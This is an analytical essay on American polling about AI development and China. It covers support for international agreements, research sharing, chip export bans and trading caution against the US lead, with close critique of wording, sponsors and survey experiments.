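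Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the survey that comes closest to asking about international control of AI development. The University of Maryland survey explained the issues to 3,610 registered voters before asking for their views, and found support for the United States working to establish an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. Such an agency could in principle oversee projects in both countries, so the question is much closer to international control than one about domestic rules. But the proposal was for an international agency in general, not a bargain with China, and the survey predates most of the recent change in opinion on both AI and China. In a later poll by the same program, 74% favored a treaty against autonomous weapons, but that question concerned one kind of weapon, not AI development as a whole.

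### Would Americans trust China to comply?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a mutual halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. People would keep access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the governments do not trust each other. A one-sentence poll question about a "pause" leaves out nearly all of these details. To measure public opinion of such an agreement, a pollster would have to explain which countries must comply, what they must stop doing, who checks, and what ordinary users would keep.

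There is little evidence on whether Americans trust China to keep an AI agreement. In a poll that America's New Majority Project had published by mid-2024, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with agreements limiting AI development. Some of them may still want an agreement, since distrust could lead someone either to reject any deal or to insist on inspections before accepting one.

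No recent poll appears to have tested whether inspections would change support for an AI agreement, and they could raise or lower it. Inspectors in Chinese data centers would make cheating harder, which should reassure people who worry about it. But a reciprocal agreement would also let Chinese inspectors into American data centers, where they might learn things the United States wanted to keep secret. A poll that asked only whether an agreement should be "verifiable" would draw respondents' attention to the benefit of inspections without mentioning this risk.

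A survey experiment could measure both effects. Pollsters would describe the same limit on AI training to three randomly chosen groups. One group would read nothing about checks, another would read that international inspectors would visit Chinese data centers, and the last would read that they would visit data centers in both countries. With 1,000 people in each group and weights as uneven as YouGov's in May, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups would be at most about

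1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 1.80 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.059,

or 6 percentage points. An experiment of that size would therefore miss a small effect but would probably catch one large enough to matter politically, such as a 10-point loss of support once respondents learned that the inspections went both ways.

### Shared research

The clearest evidence is at the top of the ladder. When YouGov asked in May whether US companies "should or should not share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies," it also asked the question with "medical" in place of "artificial intelligence." The results, in percent, were:

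| Type of research | Should share | Should not share | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10 | 53 | 36 |
| Medical | 39 | 31 | 30 |

Of the people who gave an opinion, about 16% favored sharing AI research and 56% favored sharing medical research. A 29-point difference in support is far too large to be due to chance.

YouGov asked the same sample both questions, and both were about American companies sharing research with Chinese ones. Dislike of China, suspicion of Chinese companies and a general reluctance to give research away should therefore affect both answers, as should any tendency of YouGov's volunteers to be friendlier or more hostile to China than other Americans. These factors can't easily account for the gap, which must come mostly from how people see AI compared with medicine. At least 29% of respondents said yes to sharing medical research but not to sharing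 AI research, and general hostility to China can't explain their answers.

The order of the questions might have contributed to the gap of nearly 30 points, though it would be extraordinary for order alone to produce a gap that large. The AI question comes first in the published results, and people who had just refused to share AI research may have been more willing to share medical research. YouGov also left 101 questions from the survey unpublished, some of which may have come between these two or just before them. Asking half of the sample about medicine first would have shown whether the order affected the answers.

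Why people object to cooperating on AI in particular is less clear. Military use is a more likely reason than a belief that China has less to offer in return, since people seem to rate its AI research about as highly as its scientific research as a whole. In the American Compass poll, 70% thought the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so anything that helps one can also help the other. (The remaining 30% thought Americans could do business with the companies while avoiding the military; there was no "not sure" option.) People who hold the first view have a reason to be warier of cooperating on AI than on cancer research.

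Americans could also be thinking about money, because AI research is valuable to companies competing for the same customers. Or they may be uneasy about AI itself and want less of it to spread, whoever receives it. Asking about British companies as well would help show whether Americans object to sharing AI research in general or to sharing it with China in particular.

Even so, the 53% does not show that Americans oppose every exchange of knowledge about AI. The question did not involve getting anything in return from the Chinese companies, and it did not distinguish research on making AI more capable from research on making it safer. A finding that helps Chinese engineers stop a model from resisting shutdown might also benefit Americans, just as a Chinese cure for a disease might. The "best practices" for testing that Bessent has described are probably closer to safety research than to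 what most respondents imagined, and no pollster has asked about sharing them.

Another reason for caution is that more than a third of respondents were not sure about sharing AI research, compared with 30% for medical research. But even if everyone unsure about sharing AI research came to support it, total support would reach only 46%. Joint development of AI would require companies or governments to share at least as much research, so it is unlikely to be popular. YouGov did not ask about joint development, though, and some people might prefer a joint laboratory with rules to companies giving their findings away.

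Americans object less to Chinese scientists than to Chinese companies. China Daily reports that 23% of respondents in the Committee of 100 survey would ban Chinese researchers from working at US institutions (16% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans). That question was not about AI. A scientist who moves to an American university also adds to American research, and Americans seem more willing to accept scientific exchange when knowledge enters the United States than when it leaves, though the two polls are too different to prove this.

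### Chips, and keeping AI from adversaries

Americans are nearly as reluctant to sell China AI hardware as to share AI research with it. In American Compass's May poll, 58% wanted to prohibit all AI chip sales to China, 33% would allow only less advanced chips, and 9% would allow the most advanced ones.

These figures come from two consecutive questions. Respondents first read a case for selling AI chips to China and a case for prohibiting sales, and picked a side. They then read about a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, along with arguments for and against it. The 58% includes only people who chose prohibition both times. This makes the result more reliable than one from a single yes-or-no question, because people who only mildly preferred restrictions could choose the compromise instead.

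The poll still has a slant that suits its sponsor's campaign. The question opened by stating that the United States is far ahead of China in advanced chips, which favors a ban by suggesting that the country has a lead to protect and little to lose. An argument that a ban would push China to build its own chips faster appeared only in the second question, where it counted against the compromise rather than the ban. Support for a ban might well be lower if the poll left out the opening premise or presented that argument against the ban, but it would have to fall a long way before most Americans favored selling China the best chips.

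Of those who would ban all sales, 44% were most persuaded by the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, and 17% by the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the largest possible lead. Fear of AI therefore may not make people want to cooperate with China. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may want both countries to restrain it or may want to keep China from getting it, but American Compass offered respondents only the second idea.

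The poll also asked about the importance of "winning the AI race." Half of respondents thought winning was important, according to the report's chart and main text, though its summary gives 54%. A quarter rejected the idea of a race, choosing the answer that everyone benefits from technological progress. Only 9% would sell China the most advanced chips, so at least 16% of respondents rejected the idea of a race but would still keep those chips from China.

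Results were similar in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 64% supported export controls on AI software and hardware for "China, Russia, and other adversary nations," 16% opposed them and 19% were not sure. Asked to choose between two goals for AI policy, 71% preferred keeping powerful AI "out of the hands of America's enemies" and maintaining America's strategic advantage, while 17% preferred giving developers the freedom to innovate. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports a second survey, of 1,023 likely voters on June 18, in which two-thirds ranked keeping powerful AI from adversaries above faster innovation. In the same survey, 64% favored restricting chip sales "when national security requires it," wording that makes the restriction sound necessary without any argument for it.

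These questions set security against commercial freedom, not against cooperation. A person can want to deny China American technology and also want the two governments to agree on safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June 10–11 survey, at least 26% of respondents must have held a similar pair of views, since 55% supported shared standards with other countries and 71% put keeping AI from enemies first (55 + 71 − 100 = 26). Governments have long taken this approach in arms control, negotiating over weapons they would never give each other.

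The American Compass results on trade fit the same pattern. Since 66% wanted Trump to seek more economic cooperation and 58% wanted a complete ban on chip sales, at least 24% wanted both. Investment is a common form of economic cooperation, yet 59% would prevent Chinese companies from investing in the United States. Respondents supported cooperation as a general aim far more than they supported specific cooperative measures. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which doesn't campaign for a chip ban, found something similar in 2026. Its *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports agreement between the parties both on a trade deal with Beijing and on restricting technology exports. Only 34% of Americans wanted broad cuts in trade with China, down from 57% in 2021.

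A government that wanted to follow these opinions could expand trade with China, hold advanced chips and AI research at home, and keep talking about safety. The Trump administration was doing something close to this in November 2026, when it tightened its chip controls in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. A limit on AI development would be harder to combine with these policies, because it would restrict American laboratories as well as Chinese ones.

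## Would Americans give up a lead over China for safer AI?

Opponents of strict AI rules in Washington often argue that such rules would give China the lead. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Several pollsters have tested whether the public agrees by making people choose between caution and either speed or a lead. The share choosing caution ranges from 35% to 80%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the options the pollsters offered.

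### The wordings side by side

Campaigners for regulation probably cite Gallup's result most often. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of adults in a 2025 survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), which works to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China. In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked a question that named China and also found that 80% favored caution. In April 2026, Change Research told 2,702 registered voters that the United States might lose its lead if it adopted stricter rules. Its article says that a majority still chose stricter rules but doesn't give the percentage in the text.

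In Politico's September 2026 poll, by contrast, respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, Goddard reported. The London firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online from September 13 to 15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

In a Public First survey from spring 2024, more people chose staying at the technological frontier than chose responsible development (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, *What does the public think about AI?*, 2024). In an AI Policy Institute poll from late June 2024, 50% favored using the American advantage to enforce safety and 23% favored trying to outpace China, according to TIME.

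| Poll | Cautious side | Other side | China named? | Does caution risk the lead? | Respondents and sponsor | Result, cautious side first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | No | No mention | US adults; SCSP | 80–9, 11 unsure |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development to address risks and effects within the US | Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead over China and other nations | Yes | Only by implication | 1,001 registered voters; Fox News | 80–19, 1 unsure |
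| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if the lead might pass to China | No stricter rules | Yes | Possible loss | 2,702 registered voters; Change Research | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slow down and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk | Do not accept this | Probably | Possible loss | 2,064 adults; Politico | Split |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing | Build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China | Yes | No, it uses the lead | 1,040 Americans; AI Policy Institute | 50–23 |
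| Public First, May 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if this means slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead | Stay at the frontier and develop rapidly, to have the world's most powerful systems | Yes | Loss is part of the choice | US adults; Public First | 35–43, about 22 unsure |

Only three of these six questions, those from Change Research, Politico and Public First in 2024, make people consider giving up the lead. Of the three, only Change Research found a majority for caution.

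Gallup asked respondents to weigh AI safety rules against faster development, but not whether they would accept other countries catching up as a result. Respondents may well have expected slower development to have that effect, especially since 85% agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI was already underway. In the same survey, 79% considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% favored the safety rules, at least 59% wanted both (80 + 79 − 100), and Gallup did not ask them which they would give up.

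Gallup's respondents may not have seen slower development as a drawback. Hendrix shows that in 2026 polls that did not mention a rival, between 55% and 77% of Americans thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. To someone who holds that view, "even if it means developing AI more slowly" describes a second benefit of the rules. A September 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters supports this reading. Its results sheet, *Trump and AI*, reports that 76% prioritized safety and 12% innovation when the question mentioned no drawback to either. Gallup's respondents favored the rules by slightly more, even though they had to accept slower development.

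The Fox question named a benefit of speed but no downside of caution. Voters had to choose a "top priority" for AI policy, and the cautious option was "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States." Hardly anyone wants careless development, and a voter could assume that a careful country would stay ahead anyway. In the same poll, 80% chose careful development and 63% were extremely or very concerned about AI, so at least 17% chose careful development without being highly concerned (80 + 37 − 100). The headline of Fox's article, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), changed "careful" to "slow," which is a different position and one the question did not offer.

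The cautious option in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question had the United States keep its lead and use it to stop every country, including itself, from building powerful AI. That appealed to people who wanted American dominance as well as people who wanted safety. The 50% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how willing Americans are to fall behind.

### Does support fall as the price becomes clearer?

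An obvious explanation for the table is that Americans favor caution until they consider its downsides. The best direct evidence comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, which asked the same people the same question twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% still wanted limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. The margin in favor of limits fell from 47 points to 17.

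The same people answered both times, so a difference between samples can't explain the change. But the poll had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China, and some respondents may have guessed the purpose of the second question. If the group asked its questions in the order it published them, respondents had also just been asked whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement. Nothing comparable reminded them of the risks of rapid development at home. A one-sided reminder like this probably exaggerates the effect that China would have in a balanced debate, although some people may have kept their first answer to appear consistent. Even after hearing about China, respondents favored caution by a clear margin.

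Four questions asked in a single week in September 2026 show a similar decline. The news was much the same for all four, with AI executives calling for a slowdown and Trump resisting it, so the differences are unlikely to reflect a real change in opinion.

| Dates (2026) | Question | Cautious answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 15–16 | Prioritize safety or innovation | 76% | 12% |
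| September 16–18 | AI companies should stop or slow down, or keep or increase their pace | 55% | 44% |
| September 13–15 | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue because of the benefits | 48% | 31% |
| September 13–15 | Accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind | Split | Split |

The first row comes from *Trump and AI*, the second from a CBS News/YouGov poll that Hendrix reproduces, and the last two from Politico. Support is highest when safety is presented only as a goal. It is lower when the question calls for companies to act, and lowest when the alternative offers benefits or the cautious option may make the country lose its place.

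The polls behind this decline are not fully comparable, though. The first covered likely voters and the others all adults, and Politico's pause is a more drastic step than slowing down. The mention of falling behind may also explain only part of the decline, since fewer than half of Politico's respondents supported a pause even when no rival was involved.

A poll from the following week doesn't fit this explanation well. From September 24 to 27, Quinnipiac University found that 77% of adults wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, 22 points more than CBS had found about a week earlier. With margins of error of 3.5 and 2.5 points, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points (√(3.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 4.3). Neither pollster mentioned China or any other downside. Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop or slow down "powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated," which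 gives a reason for caution and implies that the stop or slowdown would be temporary. CBS gave no reasons. A few words in favor of caution therefore accompanied a larger difference than the 16-point drop in support for limits that the reminder about China produced.

The alternative can matter just as much. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked whether to ban a local data center. When the alternative was a data center operating under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative had mandatory safeguards, only 38% chose the identically worded ban. The alternatives in Gallup's and Public First's questions differed even more. In Gallup's question the fast option came with "reducing rules for AI safety and data security," while Public First's came with "the world's most powerful systems" and no loss of safety. Compared with Gallup's question, Public First's attached a greater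 downside to caution and none to speed.

The AI Policy Institute's 2024 poll points to a third influence, the scope of the cautious option. Neither of its two questions asked respondents to accept an American loss. Yet 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, while only 50% of voters wanted to prevent any country from building powerful AI, according to TIME. The controlled approach resembles ordinary security policy, but stopping every country would require the United States to police laboratories worldwide. A person could easily favor safety and still think that unrealistic.

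### Why did Change Research find a majority when Public First did not?

Change Research's 2026 poll and Public First's 2024 poll are the hardest to reconcile. Both named China and told respondents that caution could mean losing the lead. If respondents' answers depended only on that possible loss, the results should have been much closer.

One possible reason is that opinion of AI worsened considerably between the two polls. The Chicago Council found that the share of Americans who thought its risks outweighed its benefits rose by 12 points in the last of those years. But Politico's respondents were still split in September 2026, five months after Change Research's survey, so timing can't fully explain the difference.

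Answers may also depend on how likely the question makes losing the lead sound. Change Research asked about "potentially" ceding the lead, whereas Public First's cautious option included "letting other countries like China take the lead." A respondent could accept a one-in-five risk of being overtaken for the sake of safety but refuse to fall behind for certain. But Politico also described falling behind as only a possibility, and it did not find a majority willing to accept that risk.

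A more promising explanation is that the polls offered different kinds of caution. Change Research offered stricter rules, while Politico and Public First offered slowing down, and a person can want rules on dangerous uses or data security without wanting less capable AI. Change Research's earlier results are consistent with this. In its March 2025 survey of 2,299 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive globally, but a majority also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's AI development. Presumably many of them thought the rules would be a limited burden and American companies would stay ahead anyway.

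Public First conducted both of the polls that found no majority for caution, so its respondents or methods could also explain the result. Its panel does not seem hostile to caution in general, since more of Politico's respondents supported a pause than opposed one. Still, two results from one firm are weaker evidence than two from different firms.

Questions about giving up a lead also assume that the United States has one, which many Americans doubt. In Gallup's survey, only 12% thought the country was moving ahead of others in AI, while 34% said it was keeping pace, 22% said it was falling behind and 32% were unsure. Giving up the lead is a small sacrifice for people who think it is already gone or who never cared much about it.

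What Americans would have to give up for safer AI clearly affects their answers, but so do other things. None of these pollsters varied only that sacrifice. Doing so would take the kind of randomized test covered in the next section.

### What happens to people who are not sure?

Gallup and Fox both found 80% for caution, but 9% chose speed in Gallup's poll and 19% in Fox's. Naming China, as Fox did, may have doubled support for speed. But the difference could also come from the share of respondents who were unsure, which was 11% in Gallup's poll and 1% in Fox's. If everyone who was unsure in Gallup's poll had chosen speed, the result would have been 80% to 20%, almost exactly what Fox found.

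The way the two organizations handled uncertainty could produce that difference. Fox prints "Don't know" in parentheses, the usual sign that interviewers record the answer but do not offer it. About three-quarters of its respondents spoke to a live interviewer by telephone, and declining to answer a person takes more effort than ticking a box. People who would have ticked "not sure" have to go somewhere, and they may pick whichever option sounds safer, or the one they heard last. (Fox rotated the order of the options, so the second habit would not have favored either side overall.)

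Without the unsure respondents, 90% favor caution in Gallup's poll (80 ÷ 89) and 81% do in Fox's (80 ÷ 99). Leaving them out makes the comparison fairer only if they would split like everyone else when pressed to choose. There's no particular reason to expect that, because people with no firm opinion about AI have probably read less about it and may be more easily swayed by a phrase about China.

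Unsure respondents matter more in the closer polls. In Public First's 2024 survey, about 22% did not choose. If they had all favored responsible development, it would have won by 57% to 43%, and if they had all favored the frontier, it would have lost by 65% to 35%. So there was no majority either for accepting the loss of the lead or for insisting on keeping it. Dupont and colleagues fairly describe the results as mixed.

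Pressing people for an answer has advantages too. Voters sometimes have to choose between two candidates with different policies, and a large "not sure" group can hide people who lean one way but prefer not to think about it. But a result such as 80% to 19% with 1% unsure does not mean that 99% of voters had considered the question before the pollster called.

### Agreement bias

Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people agree out of politeness, some because they are tired, and some because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. The bias affects answers to agree/disagree questions and to long lists of policies to support or oppose.

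A pollster can detect people's tendency to agree with any statement by giving a statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half. Suppose 70% of one half agree that the United States should accept slower AI development for the sake of safety, and 55% of the other half agree that it should not. If the two halves are alike, at least 25% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given (70 + 55 − 100), and true support for slower development could be anywhere between 45% and 70%.

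No pollster in the table published a test of this kind for AI and China, but Dupont and colleagues found something that resembles it. Besides the forced choice, they gave respondents a list of arguments for staying in the lead and for responsible development, and respondents agreed almost equally with all of them. In the same survey, majorities wanted ten AI policies now, while 60% agreed that the country needed to move cautiously before creating new laws. Agreement bias may explain this, or respondents may have been ambivalent, since a sensible person can see merit in both sets of arguments. Either way, a campaigner could have published one half of the list and reported strong public support for that side.

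In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with each of three statements about controlling AI. The highest figure was for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. When the same people chose between two policies, they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Support was about 20 points lower in these choices than for the statements. The questions covered different subjects, so the gap does not measure agreement bias, but it is consistent with the idea that support looks larger when a question offers no alternative.

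Trade-off questions largely avoid the problem of respondents simply agreeing, because they offer two statements to choose from. But the wording can still flatter one option. Fox used "careful" for the cautious option and Public First used "responsibly," and both words make the alternative sound reckless. The 2024 result is more striking because responsible development trailed despite the more flattering wording.

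Ratings of separate goals have the opposite weakness, because respondents can rate one goal highly without giving up another. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, slightly under half of adults called competing with China extremely or very important, while eight in 10 said the same of human control. At least a quarter of respondents must have rated both goals highly. The ratings only suggest which goal people would protect if the two conflicted.

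### Does it matter who pays for a poll?

A sponsor can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions, the answer options, and which results to publicize. Readers usually see only the publicized results.

The sponsors of the trade-off questions have different interests. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, as TIME noted. SCSP is concerned with national security and American competitiveness. The director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of AI, wrote a foreword to Public First's 2024 report arguing that the United States must stay at the frontier and that the media regularly vilify AI. Fox News and Politico want news stories, an interest that does not consistently favor either side. Fox employs one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its polls together, which should make partisan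 wording less likely.

These interests do not predict the results very well. The largest margin for caution came from the survey sponsored by SCSP, which is security-minded, and the AI Policy Institute's 50% was well below it. If SCSP wanted to show that Americans demand speed, this result was inconvenient for it and deserves a little more trust. But 79% in the same survey thought it important to be ahead, so the survey offers some support for either argument.

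The clearest example of a poll whose sponsor had a stake in the result is one for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members' work is threatened by AI. In March 2026 it found that AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America should lead China in technology (Jones 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The campaign's report called AI "a vote-moving issue." The comparison is weak evidence about a trade-off, because more people can support guardrails than support leading China without being willing to give up the lead to get them. Copyright protection for musicians also has little to do with whether China builds a stronger model.

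Sponsors can also shape opinion by leaving out evidence. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) compiles dozens of polls for lawmakers, including Gallup's, Fox's and the AI Policy Institute's. It omits Public First's 2024 survey and the fall from 66% to 50% that America's New Majority Project found. Under a heading about competition with China, it cites the 75% of each party who preferred a careful approach in 2024, but that approach meant keeping dangerous tools from America's enemies. It also repeats "go slow" from Fox's headline. The memo's figures are accurate, but a lawmaker who read only the memo would get the wrong idea of how people respond when America might lose its lead.

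America's New Majority Project is also open about the purpose of its figures. Under the heading "How to use this data," it tells readers that the threat of China can soften support for restrictions. To its credit, it also admits that rapid development remains a minority position.

The one-page results sheet for *Trump and AI* lists the sample, the weighting and a margin of error of 4 points, but not who commissioned the poll, so the sponsor can't be assessed. The result is plausible because it is close to Gallup's, but on its own it would deserve little weight.

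The most useful check on a poll is to read the full question before looking at the sponsor's name, because advocacy groups and newspapers can both ask fair or lopsided questions. The sponsor is still a reason to look more closely, and it matters most when the exact wording is missing.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

These trade-off questions, like the polls on pauses and bans, are about the United States slowing down alone, so they don't measure American support for a limit that would also bind China.

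A voter might most want both countries to slow down, accept both racing as second best, and least want the United States to slow down alone. In a trade-off question, this voter would choose speed because a mutual slowdown is not an option. A pollster would then count the voter as an opponent of caution, even though the voter has a strong reason to want a treaty. Some of the 43% who chose the frontier in 2024 seem to have reasoned this way. One of them, a Republican man aged 55 to 64, told Public First that other countries would have no limits and that "if we put limits on they will pass us." A limit that also bound those countries would answer his objection, provided he trusted them to keep it.

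Others would object to any limit. Several respondents in the same survey wanted the United States to be the most powerful country in the world or did not want China ahead in anything. A treaty that froze the two countries at the same level would not satisfy them. Public First published only a selection of comments, so they can't be used to estimate how many people hold each view.

The same reasoning helps explain why, in Politico's results, 63% think AI could destroy humanity yet so many refuse to slow down. This is partly because the 63% includes people with quite different levels of worry. 17% called destruction "almost certain," 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, while another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. But even a very worried person might refuse to slow down alone, because a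 Chinese laboratory could build the same dangerous system a year later. The United States would then have lost its lead, and the danger would remain.

Choosing caution does not imply support for a treaty, since some people may want strict domestic rules without an international agreement. One of Public First's respondents regarded China as a threat but still chose responsible development, because "I think we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok." He may have meant dealing with China through a treaty or through military strength.

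Two results from 2024 come slightly closer to support for a mutual limit. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 50% wanted to prevent any country from building powerful AI, which would include China, but through American enforcement rather than consent. In Public First's survey, 59% wanted governments to create an intergovernmental organization now to monitor AI safety and security. Only 35% had been willing to let other countries take the lead, so at least 24% of Americans wanted the organization but did not choose the cautious side of the trade-off. Monitoring is much less demanding than a limit, and agreement bias may have inflated support for everything on that list. Still, these responses show that people can refuse to fall behind and also want international oversight.

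The existing polls don't let respondents say that the United States should slow AI development only if China does the same and inspectors can confirm it. People who hold this view have had to choose between slowing whatever China does, not slowing at all, and "not sure." Pollsters could find out how many people hold it by adding it as an answer.

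## Does talk of a race or of a shared danger change people's answers?

The trade-off polls differ in sponsor, date, sample and answer options as well as wording, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of talk of a race. A survey experiment can, because the pollster randomly assigns respondents to read different versions of a text and then asks everyone the same question. Random assignment spreads Republicans, worriers and careless readers roughly evenly across the groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the text is the likely cause.

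Random assignment also reduces the problem of volunteer panels. If volunteers like AI more than other Americans do, measured support will be too high in every group, but the error mostly cancels when the pollster subtracts one group's result from another's. A smaller worry is that volunteers might react to a message differently from other people.

A difference in answers between groups shown different wording is a framing effect only if both groups face the same choice. Calling AI development a race describes the situation in a particular way. Telling people that new rules could give China the lead also adds a downside to one of the options, so people who change their answer may be responding to that downside rather than to the framing. Many real messages both frame the situation and add a downside.

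### Three messages about an arms race

The early benchmark is an experiment in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), the report that also asked Americans how likely cooperation with China was. YouGov interviewed 2,000 adults for it from June 6 to 14, 2018. All of them read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter of them, the control group, read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three additional messages:

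- **Stay ahead.** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI to keep ahead of China. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **Risk of war.** The two countries may rush to deploy military systems that they do not fully understand or control, which could cause a rapid escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition over AI is the "most likely cause of World War Three."
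- **Common humanity.** This message gives the same account of the danger, but the quotation is from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warns that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization and adds that good management could make it a benefit to the world.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The cooperation statement gave two examples, collaboration between American and Chinese laboratories and common safety standards, which are far apart on the cooperation ladder, so someone who wanted the standards but not the joint research had to give one answer to both.

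The table shows the percentages who agreed and disagreed, and an average score calculated from the published answers. Scores run from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree." People who answered "don't know" are assigned the average score, following Zhang and Dafoe's rule.

| Message | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Invest: score | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree | Cooperate: score |
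|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49 | 14 | 0.61 | 49 | 16 | 0.55 |
| Stay ahead | 48 | 17 | 0.54 | 46 | 19 | 0.46 |
| Risk of war | 46 | 20 | 0.45 | 50 | 16 | 0.61 |
| Common humanity | 50 | 13 | 0.60 | 51 | 15 | 0.60 |

In Zhang and Dafoe's study, only the warning that an arms race could cause a world war changed people's answers, and only on military investment. People who read it became somewhat less supportive of that investment but not noticeably more supportive of working with China.

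### What does the "27%" measure?

The risk-of-war message lowered the share of people who agreed with military investment by 3 points, from 49% to 46%. Zhang and Dafoe describe this as a 27% reduction in agreement, which could be misread as a fall of 27 points.

The 27% appears to be the relative fall in the average score:

(0.613 − 0.446) ÷ 0.613 ≈ 0.27.

This percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers had been scored from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), the averages would have been 3.61 and 3.45, a fall of less than 5%. A more informative measure is the drop in the average, about 0.17 on a four-point range. Most of the movement was at the ends of the scale, as "strongly agree" fell from 23% to 18% and total disagreement rose from 14% to 20%. The same report's executive summary fairly describes the effect as a slight decrease.

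Even this modest effect is uncertain. Ignoring the survey weights, the margin of error for the difference between two groups' average scores is about 0.14, and chance would produce a gap as large as 0.17 between identical groups about 1.5 times in 100. That passes the usual test of 5 in 100. But with three messages and two statements, there were six chances to find an effect. If none of the messages had done anything, and the six comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm would have been

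1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26.

A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that would lower the threshold to about 0.8%, and the risk-of-war effect would not be statistically significant. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* shows that Zhang and Dafoe applied this correction to other questions in the survey, but there is no sign that they applied it to this experiment.

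The common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents and nuclear escalation as the risk-of-war message, yet its readers supported military investment almost exactly as much as the control group did. This is another reason to be cautious about the risk-of-war effect. If the effect is real, the description of the danger can't have been enough to cause it. Musk's mention of a world war may have caused it, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled the warning's effect in the common-humanity message. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, because the two quotations differ in speaker, content and tone.

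### Why did the call to stay ahead do so little?

The stay-ahead message did not increase support for military investment, which is surprising if talk of a race makes people want to compete. Support was slightly lower among people who read the message, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

One explanation is that the control group had also just read about an arms race. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of extra emphasis on the race, and could have missed a large effect of the word "race" itself. Many respondents may also have already thought China was strong in AI, in which case they would have learned little from a memo warning that it was catching up. In GovAI's separate question about research quality, which asked each respondent about only one country, 53% rated Chinese AI research above average or the best in the world, compared with 46% for American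 research.

Zhang and Dafoe compared each message with the control group, but the published answers also allow a direct comparison between the race message and the danger message. The average score for cooperation was 0.46 among people who read the call to stay ahead and 0.61 among those who read about the risk of war. The gap of 0.15 is just above the margin of error of 0.14 and is in the direction that campaigners on both sides would expect. But it is one of a dozen possible comparisons between the four groups, and it deserves little weight if an analyst picks it out after seeing the results.

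### How small an effect could the experiment detect?

Each group had about 500 people. When answers are near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two such groups is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.062,

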